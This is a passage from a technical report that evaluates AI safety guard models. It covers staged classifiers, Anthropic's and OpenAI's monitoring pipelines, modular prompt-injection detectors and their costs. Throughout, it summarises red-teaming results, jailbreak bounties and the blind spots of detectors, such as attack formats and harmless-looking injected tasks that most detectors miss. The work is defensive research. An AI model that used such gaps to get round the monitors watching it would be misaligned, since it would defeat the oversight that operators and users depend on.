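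A perfect router would make the larger guard unnecessary. It would send an example to the larger guard only when the smaller one was wrong, and since there are only two possible verdicts, the system could reverse the smaller guard's verdict instead. Predicting exactly which verdicts are wrong is therefore as hard as getting them all right. A realistic router can only find cases where the smaller guard is fairly likely to be wrong and a second opinion is worth the extra computation.

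Lee and colleagues measured how well the router identified hard examples, again using F1. The router averaged 0.496 across six datasets. A simpler rule, which sent the larger guard any example to which the smaller guard assigned a probability of harm between about 0.11 and 0.89, averaged 0.347. This rule often sent examples that the larger guard also got wrong, because the smaller guard's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the larger guard will be right. Adjusting the smaller guard's probabilities with three standard calibration methods made the rule perform worse.

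An F1 of about 0.5 is still low. If precision and recall were both 0.5, the router would miss half the hard examples, and half the examples it passed on would gain nothing from the larger guard.

The router worked fairly well on data from new sources. Trained only on WildGuardMix, it scored 0.543 on that dataset's prompts with replies, 0.568 on ToxicChat and 0.512 on HarmBench. But on OpenAI's moderation dataset it scored 0.350, below the simple rule's 0.417. When Lee and colleagues replaced the smaller guard's activations with those of ModernBERT, an unrelated encoder, the router overfitted badly. Giving it the larger guard's activations as well improved its accuracy but made the system slower than running the larger guard on everything.

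### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The most thorough public tests of a staged system come from Anthropic, which built one to reduce the cost of an earlier defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes that earlier defence as two language models that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it at any token.

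The name refers to a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For example, it may help with high-school chemistry but not with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write harmful and harmless training examples, so the developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new data.

In an automated test, a chatbot with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

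Those costs are for a version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's best-known result is for an earlier prototype, which was built on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused far more harmless requests. In that test, 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in an area. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a later public challenge found one.

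### Judging the prompt and reply together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system was vulnerable because it judged prompts and replies separately. Some harmful exchanges look harmless to a classifier that reads only the prompt or only the reply.

A single "exchange classifier" replaced the pair. It first checks the prompt, then reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the chatbot writes it. It is a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no special training for reading both sides of the exchange. Because it is larger than the model that had been checking replies, it cost 50% more to run than the earlier system.

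### Why the first stage was 77% of the bill

To cut that cost, the researchers added a first stage that screened all traffic, using an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second-stage model. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own collections, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which they fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

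If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cost rule gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%. Passing on fewer exchanges could therefore save at most the other 23%, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage to save more.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from staging. The newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for staging. The rule predicts a factor of 2.3. Some of the difference may arise because the cost ratio between the stages is only approximate.

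### A probe as the first stage

The final system's first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations at every layer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge a reply before it is finished, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences and then diverge, one of them into harmful territory. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that opening at about 50% because it appears under both labels. The researchers made two changes:

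- They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm.
- They weighted each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score there before its conversion to a probability. Positions that the probe already considers harmless have low values of z and barely affect training, while a confident false alarm is penalised heavily.

The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the previous first-stage model and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

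Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of the two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's errors. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

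The finished system works as follows:

1. The probe reads every exchange while the chatbot writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the reply continues.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

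Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The table compares it with its predecessors. The first row is a reimplementation of the original design.

| System | Computation, if the earlier design = 100 | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
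| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

When the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, the total cost depends almost entirely on the share of cases the probe passes on. Running the newer classifier on every case would cost a third of 150, or 50. Running it on only the 5.5% passed on would cost 2.75, reasonably close to the published 3.5.

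Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But the trial ran on Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet models normally cost less to run than Opus models, so the same second stage would probably add more than 1% to Sonnet's cost.

The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. The reimplementation of the same design refused 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that figure is about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused, and some of the refused queries were presumably harmful.

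### Did each version get harder to break?

Anthropic paid people to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The table's last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts on the assumption that every query had the same chance of success and that the outcomes were independent.

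| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the final system as the most robust, but they report no confidence intervals, and the intervals calculated for the four systems all overlap. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. If it were only as robust as the two-stage system, that chance would be almost 50%.

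There is somewhat better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, which would support the exchange classifier rather than staging. The three systems that read both sides had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the system that doesn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4% or 5% of the time.

Even these calculations are too generous, because the conditions changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The sample questions probably made participants more effective, while the smaller rewards for partial successes may have discouraged them from reporting those. The systems also protected different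 chatbots, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

Discovery times don't settle the ranking either. The final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the paper presents this as the longest minimum discovery time of any version. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if all the discoveries are equally hard. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

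No bounty participant found an attack on the two-stage system that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand well-resourced attackers. The paper reports no universal jailbreak of the final system, but it doesn't describe a comparable expert effort to find one.

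Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak of the early prototype to a software error that let text through after a classifier had flagged it. Adding stages creates more places for such errors, so an operator has to test the whole pipeline as well as the models in it.

### What a first stage doesn't have to do

Anthropic's results support using cheap first stages but not small stand-alone guards. The final probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the share that the whole system refused. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, Claude would refuse about one exchange in 18.

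With refusals capped at 0.1%, the model that had served as the first stage let through more attacks than the larger classifier behind it. Anthropic hasn't published either model's parameter count, so the first stage may not be small in the sense this report uses.

An operator putting a small encoder in front of a large guard needs to know the encoder's recall at a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%. Neither average F1 nor recall at a 1% false-positive rate provides that. A guard that does poorly on both measures could still make a good first stage, as guard B shows.

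The first stage's recall also has to stay high when the attack changes. *False Floors* (2026) studied systems that send each request to a cheaper or more expensive chatbot depending on how risky it looks. One model flagged 99% to 100% of attacks written in three standard formats, 45% in a fourth and 6.7% in a fifth, which was also the most successful. If a guard's first stage behaved like that, the system could catch at most 6.7% of attacks in the fifth format, however good its second stage was.

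The same study shows why a staged system should be compared with its cheap model running alone. Twelve of the thirteen systems were variants built on one cheap model. That model had a harm rate of zero on its own, and passing requests to the more expensive model raised the rate by 0.27 percentage points. In the thirteenth system, built on a different cheap model, passing requests on cut the rate from 5.9% to 0.3%.

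### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI gives its first stage an easier task, deciding only whether a conversation concerns biology. A reasoning model then judges the danger. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, the two stages cover all traffic to the model's reasoning versions and check users' messages, calls to external tools and final replies.

The topic classifier has a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of the conversations it passes on have nothing to do with biology. These use extra computation, but the reasoning model can still clear them. The reasoning model has a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult test that includes attacks an earlier version had missed.

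OpenAI measured the topic classifier's recall on biology of any kind and the reasoning model's recall on dangerous biology in hard cases, so their product, 80%, isn't the system's recall. The reasoning model probably catches more than 83.8% of ordinary dangerous requests. The 4% of biology conversations that the topic classifier misses would matter most if attackers could get their requests into that group, and the published figures don't show whether they can.

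FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking these defences. It found a potential way past the monitoring system, but the model's answers were much worse when the attack worked. It found no attack that got high-quality answers past every layer.

The second stage can still use a lot of computation when the first selects traffic by topic. OpenAI says that in some recent launches, reasoning about safety took up to 16% of its total computation, even though smaller classifiers choose some of what the reasoning model reads. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI's reasoning model also checks images and video and applies many policies besides those on weapons. OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background to avoid delaying users, and can still intervene.

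OpenAI has since begun to read its models' activations too. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers to its defences against cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* doesn't specify the classifiers' accuracy or whether they determine what a more expensive model reads, as Anthropic's probe does.

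## What is gained and lost by combining several specialised detectors?

A modular defence that combines several specialised detectors can catch attacks that a single detector would miss, but false alarms add up because any detector can block a text by itself. In the staged systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use, by contrast, a second model checks a suspicion before the service blocks anything. The extra recall is worth the false alarms only if the detectors miss different attacks, and many available detectors share base models and training data, so they may miss the same ones.

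### How a modular defence works

A modular defence uses a separate small model to detect each threat: jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful content and personal data. The models process the same text in parallel, and each has its own threshold and retraining schedule.

Protect AI, which sells specialised detectors and now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, argues for combining several of them in *Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025). It says that a single threshold for every threat suits none of them, that small models are quick to retrain when a new attack appears, and that if one detector crashes, the others keep working.

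Setting a separate threshold for each detector makes sense, since an operator may accept more false alarms to stop fraudulent payments than to stop swearing. Retraining each detector separately also avoids what happened to GuardChain's Mamba model, which got much worse at spotting toxic comments after it was trained on jailbreaks. But the claim of "no single point of failure" is true only of crashes. If the injection detector misses an injection, the personal-data detector probably won't catch it, so each detector is a single point of failure for its own threat.

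Protect AI gives little evidence on accuracy. It reports an F1 of 0.97 for a small encoder and 0.81 for a 1.5-billion-parameter decoder, but doesn't describe the test. It also cites millions of downloads, which don't measure how well a detector works.

Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall is also modular, but only one of its parts is a small guard model. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three components:

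- Prompt Guard 2, a small encoder that looks for explicit jailbreak techniques in users' prompts and in material from outside sources.
- AlignmentCheck, a larger model that reads an agent's reasoning and looks for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal.
- CodeShield, a conventional program that checks generated code against fixed rules.

If a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post, there is no prompt injection for Prompt Guard to detect, but CodeShield can still reject the code.

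### Adding up the false alarms

Suppose a service runs five detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and blocks a text if any of them flags it. If their false alarms are independent, a harmless text passes all five with probability 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so the service wrongly blocks 4.9% of harmless texts.

To hold the combined false-positive rate of five independent detectors at 1%, each must have a rate f such that (1 − f)^5 = 0.99, or about 0.2%. Reaching that rate requires higher thresholds, which lower recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate catches about 61% at 0.2%.

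Specialised detectors mostly look for different things. If only one of the five can recognise a given attack, the service's recall on it falls from 80% to 61%. That loss wouldn't matter if all five looked for the same attacks and missed them independently, because the chance that all five miss would be 0.39^5, or less than 1%.

An operator can divide the false alarms unequally. The detector for the most damaging threat could have a false alarm rate of 0.6% and the other four 0.1% each, which still adds up to about 1%.

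### Do the detectors miss different inputs?

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that judge the same inputs. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 4% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 12% if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, it is 20%, because the second detector catches no attacks that the first misses.

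Detectors trained on the same examples tend to have the same blind spots. Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, GLiGuard and Protect AI's detectors are all built on DeBERTa-family encoders, and several of the guards in earlier comparisons trained on WildGuardMix. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying detectors from different vendors is weak evidence that they are independent, because vendors use overlapping public data, common base models and the same test suites.

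Combining copies of the same model trained from different random seeds doesn't help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter judges that differed only in their training seed and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. These were general-purpose judges, but the same problem probably applies to small guards.

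Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a 7-billion-parameter chatbot protected by seven safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard and two probes but no small stand-alone guard. Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. The guard alone cut that to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The other six together cut it to 57%, and the best of those six alone cut it to 65%. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member.

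The full stack greatly increased false refusals. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the chatbot with the guard refused 26% and the full stack refused 83%. On 400 other borderline prompts, the figures were 35% and 99.5%.

When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the harmless prompts in the first set were refused by at least one of them. The combined stack refused more because two of its safeguards alter the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, which affects later steps. Detectors that run side by side on the same unaltered text avoid this problem, so these results overstate how many harmless prompts a purely modular design would refuse.

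The safeguards seem to share misses largely because some harmful requests are easier to get answered, whatever detectors surround the chatbot. Two separate runs of the attack on the undefended chatbot succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that.

### One shared encoder or several separate models?

Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, compare five designs for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. They work for Javelin, another security vendor. Most versions have about 0.4 billion parameters, and all were trained on about 120,000 examples:

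- Sharanga is a plain encoder with one simple output layer.
- Mahendra also learns which tokens deserve the most weight, and has a deeper output network.
- Vaishnava and Ashwina pass the encoder's output to sets of decision trees.
- Raudra uses one encoder for both threats, but gives each threat its own token weights and output network.

Datta and Rajasekar found Raudra the most robust overall. On Javelin's own benchmark, Raudra's best version was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Mahendra, 91.3% for GPT-4o and 86.1% for the larger Prompt Guard 2.

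One shared encoder handled both jailbreaks and injections well, which counts against strict separation. But Datta and Rajasekar never trained two separate encoders for comparison, so the results don't show that sharing is better. They also merged jailbreaks and injections into a single "malicious" class for scoring, so the tests don't measure whether Raudra can tell the two apart.

Raudra's lead also depends on the test. Averaged over five other test sets, GPT-4o scored 97.1%, Raudra 92.8% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 91.8%. One of those sets consists of attacks from a tool called garak, which also supplied some of Javelin's training data. Raudra's average ranged from 85.3% to 92.8% depending on which of three encoders it used.

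A shared encoder, like GLiGuard's, needs only one forward pass for all its tasks. But retraining it for one threat can change its verdicts on the others. A developer could freeze the encoder and retrain only one output network, but that detector would then be limited to the distinctions the encoder already makes.

### Which combinations work best?

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences alone and in combination. Some check the prompt, some rewrite it, and others check the reply. From 19 attacks, Luo and Han chose five that worked well on undefended chatbots, then used four measures:

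- Security is the average percentage cut in attack success. An attack counts as successful on a harmful goal if any attempt within a fixed budget of queries works.
- Usefulness is the percentage change in how well the chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions fare against a reference model's, with another language model as the judge.
- Memory is the total number of parameters in the defence.
- Delay is the change in average response time.

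Among the prompt checkers, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 cut attack success by 54.0% and usefulness by 0.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, cut attack success by 70.1% and usefulness by 6.7%. Luo and Han didn't compare the two at an equal false-positive rate, so a stricter threshold might have reduced the larger model's loss of usefulness.

Using both detectors cut attack success by 82.3% and usefulness by 7.0%. The small detector, Prompt Guard, removed about two fifths of the attacks that got past the large one, with almost no further loss of usefulness. Adding it to the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard was similarly effective, increasing the reduction in attack success from 79.9% to 86.7% with no measurable further loss of usefulness. This is the best evidence here for a modular design. The combination probably works because Prompt Guard detects attempts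 to disguise a request, while the larger guards detect harmful content.

Prompt Guard and WildGuard still tend to miss the same attacks. Prompt Guard alone leaves 46.0% of attack success, and WildGuard alone leaves 20.1%. If their misses were independent, the pair would leave about 9%, but it left 13.3%. This is only a rough check, because the percentages are averages over five different attacks.

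The table shows the combinations that Luo and Han recommend for different priorities.

| Priority | Checks on the prompt | Checks on the reply | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Parameters | Change in delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
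| Memory | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The security combination also adds a reminder to the prompt, telling the chatbot to behave responsibly. All three winners include Prompt Guard, a small specialist, but even the lightest also has a 7-billion-parameter guard. *CASCADE* therefore supports adding a small specialist to a large guard, but not replacing the large guard with several small ones.

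The main attacks ran on two old chatbots, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On two newer ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the three combinations still cut attack success by 85% to 100%. The lightest combination wrongly rejected 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. But the lightest also lost the most usefulness, so an operator can't judge from either measure alone how much the defence will annoy users. None of the attacks adapted to the defences.

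### Prompt-injection detectors inside agents

A small detector can screen each e-mail, web page or file for injections before an agent reads it. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that, on Meta's private benchmark of jailbreaks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The models' names give their sizes as 86 and 22 million parameters, but they have about 279 and 71 million including the embedding tables.

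Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the text that agents read. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model or an attacker. Liu then planted known injections, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third test, BIPIA, hides injections in e-mails, tables and code.

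The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The "tasks blocked" column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector raised at least one false alarm at its default threshold.

| Detector | Parameters | Tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.18 billion | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
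| PIGuard | 0.18 billion | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.28 billion | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 0.07 billion | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.31 billion | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted as a judge | 8 billion | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

The best small detector beat the 8-billion-parameter judge on all three tests, though Liu gave the judge only one prompt and no special training. Small detectors can therefore do this job well, but their results vary widely between tests.

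Training data explains much of the variation. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which accounts for its 95.1% score on BIPIA. Its training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones that weren't in its training data, so training on an attack's wording didn't help it catch the same attack inside a tool output. Horizon-Labs had trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

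False alarms add up in agents because one task involves several tool outputs. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 tool outputs, so five independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of outputs would interrupt about 16% of harmless tasks. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't predict its rate on tool outputs. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business e-mails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, including some short, harmless confirmation messages.

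Some of the detectors miss different attacks. On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that alter the answer to the user's own question but only 16% of one group of code attacks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second, so the two together would catch more than either alone. PIGuard and another detector, InjecGuard, gave identical scores on every input, so running both would add nothing. Nearly every detector missed most injections that ask the agent to do an unrelated, harmless-looking task.

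Prompt Guard 2 also missed many injections outside its speciality in other tests. It caught only about 2% in one test in *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies injections that wait for a trigger, measured a recall of 13.6% at the default threshold. Retraining the model on such attacks closed most of the gap but raised its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%. The vendors' suggestion that a single module is easy to replace holds only if someone retests it on ordinary traffic each time.

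Probes on the agent's own activations have a similar weakness. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier could reach an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the usual test using only text length and position in the conversation. They retrained probes on six models with harmless conversations that matched the attacked ones. In familiar applications, this cut the false alarm rate on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%. The same data also improved a filter that reads only text.

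### What a detector can't replace

Even the best detector in Liu's study missed 18% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 18% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time. The study also used attacks fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers would do better.

Limits on what an agent may do don't depend on recognising the attack. An agent that summarises product reviews doesn't need access to the user's e-mail or bank account, and without that access, instructions hidden in a review can't make it leak messages or send money. Kale and Vishwanath describe a real case in which a crafted e-mail made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. Removing either Copilot's access to private data or its means of sending that data out would have prevented the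 leak.

Some systems also keep untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. Liu recommends combining detectors with such defences, and Chennabasappa and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a final layer of defence. Their results show why one small detector isn't enough. Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck together cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but this required a larger model to audit the agent's reasoning, and the agent completed fewer of its tasks.

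Permissions can't stop every attack either. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, so an injection could change the recipient without exceeding the agent's permissions. The operator could require the user to confirm any payment to a new recipient, which would protect the account even if every detector missed the injection.

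## What do small guard models save in money, energy and delay?

Small guard models run faster than large ones, by a factor of less than three to about forty, depending on which large guard they are compared with. For a busy service, the money this saves can be much less than the cost of the guard's mistakes.

A defence is sustainable if the operator can afford to keep running it. The guard must be cheap enough to check every request and to retrain as attacks change, and it must use little energy and hardware. A small encoder that runs on an ordinary processor meets the hardware requirement, but it may still need expensive newly labelled examples whenever attackers find a new method.

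### How much faster are small guards?

Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard, their 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, on one Nvidia A100, a graphics card for data centres. In batches of four texts, GLiGuard processed 133 texts a second and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed 8.2, a 16-fold difference. When they measured delay, apparently on one text at a time, GLiGuard was almost 17 times as fast on texts of 64 tokens but only 6.6 times as fast on texts of 1,024 tokens.

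Much of this gap in speed comes from how much text each guard generates. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters, yet it was faster than Qwen3Guard because it generates only "yes" or "no". Halving Qwen3Guard's size from 8 to 4 billion parameters cut its delay by at most 7%. GLiGuard was three to five times as fast as ShieldGemma.

The test may also understate how fast the large guards can run. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed about 2.3 texts a second at every batch size, while the 8-billion-parameter version's speed rose from 2.5 to 19 texts a second as the batch size grew to 16. The smaller model should have been at least as fast, so something was probably wrong with its set-up.

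Minko and colleagues timed GLiNER Guard on an A100, one request at a time. It took 0.019 seconds per request, while WildGuard took 0.744, about 39 times as long. YuFeng-XGuard, the most accurate guard in their comparison, has 8 billion parameters but took only 0.051 seconds.

The table gives the delays from both studies, all on an A100.

| Guard | Parameters | Text length | Time per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
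| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 64 tokens | 26 ms |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 1,024 tokens | 73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 64 tokens | 426 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 1,024 tokens | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 64 tokens | 85 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 1,024 tokens | 314 ms |
| GLiNER Guard | 0.145 billion | Not stated | 19 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | Not stated | 51 ms |
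| WildGuard | 7 billion | Not stated | 744 ms |

Times from different studies are hard to compare. Majhi and colleagues also ran WildGuard on an A100, one request at a time, and measured 418 milliseconds, little more than half the time Minko and colleagues found.

A user who waits several seconds for a reply won't notice whether the guard took 19 or 51 milliseconds. The difference matters more when an agent checks 20 tool outputs one after another. GLiNER Guard would add about 0.4 seconds to the task, YuFeng-XGuard 1 second and WildGuard 15.

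These delays also apply only when no other requests are waiting. Minko and colleagues grouped requests that arrived close together and processed 193 a second with a compact GLiNER Guard on one A100, almost four times as many as when they processed them one at a time. Grouping made some requests take much longer, but 99% finished within a second.

Small models aren't always fast on ordinary processors. Cruz Filho and colleagues report that their distilled encoder takes about 24 milliseconds per request on one, while they say large guards take seconds. But Mamba, the 130-million-parameter model in GuardChain, took 24 milliseconds on an A100 GPU and 1,696 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, because the software fell back on a slow step-by-step method.

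### Does a small guard cost a fifth as much, or an eightieth?

Majhi and colleagues say that a classifier on an ordinary processor costs 45 or 80 times less per request than a neural guard, but also that it costs about a fifth as much. The figures refer to different pairs of models. They convert time into money with this formula:

price per million requests = hourly price of the machine × milliseconds per request / 3.6

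LightGBM takes 49.4 milliseconds per request on a machine that costs $0.202 an hour, so a million requests take about 13.7 hours and cost $2.77. The table gives the paper's estimates for processing one request at a time. The first two classifiers ran on a 32-core server and the others on an A100.

| Classifier | Parameters | Time per request | Price per million requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
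| Support vector machine (words) | – | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | – | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.18 billion | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 41.3 ms | $11.53 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 418.2 ms | $140.78 |

The support vector machine is 80 times cheaper than Gemma and 45 times cheaper than DeBERTa, while LightGBM costs a fifth as much as Gemma. Only the 18-fold price difference between DeBERTa and WildGuard compares a small neural guard with a large one.

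The price for the support vector machine seems slightly too low. At the stated $0.202 an hour, it would be $0.19, and the two largest ratios would fall to about 72 and 41.

A bigger problem is that the researchers estimated all the prices for rented machines on which they never ran the models. They priced the neural models for a cheaper Amazon machine whose graphics card is slower than an A100, and the other classifiers as if a machine with four virtual processors matched their 32-core server. Both assumptions may make the prices too low.

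Processing one request at a time also wastes most of a graphics card's capacity. On an A100, GLiGuard processed 34 texts a second one at a time and 253 a second in batches of 16. If batching sped up DeBERTa as much, its price would fall to about $1.03, below LightGBM's $2.77. But an ordinary processor can also handle several requests in parallel, so which option is cheaper would depend on the traffic.

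Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain, which runs LightGBM first and sends only some prompts on to Mamba, costs $3.58 per million requests on unfamiliar prompts, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on everything. Their estimate omits the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts that reach Mamba. Including it raises the total to $4.15, which is $2.77 for LightGBM on every prompt plus $1.38 for Mamba on 20.3% of them. GuardChain is also slower than Mamba alone, at 42.8 milliseconds against 24.3, because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba.

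### How much computation does a guard add?

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The computation for a text is therefore about:

2 × parameters × tokens

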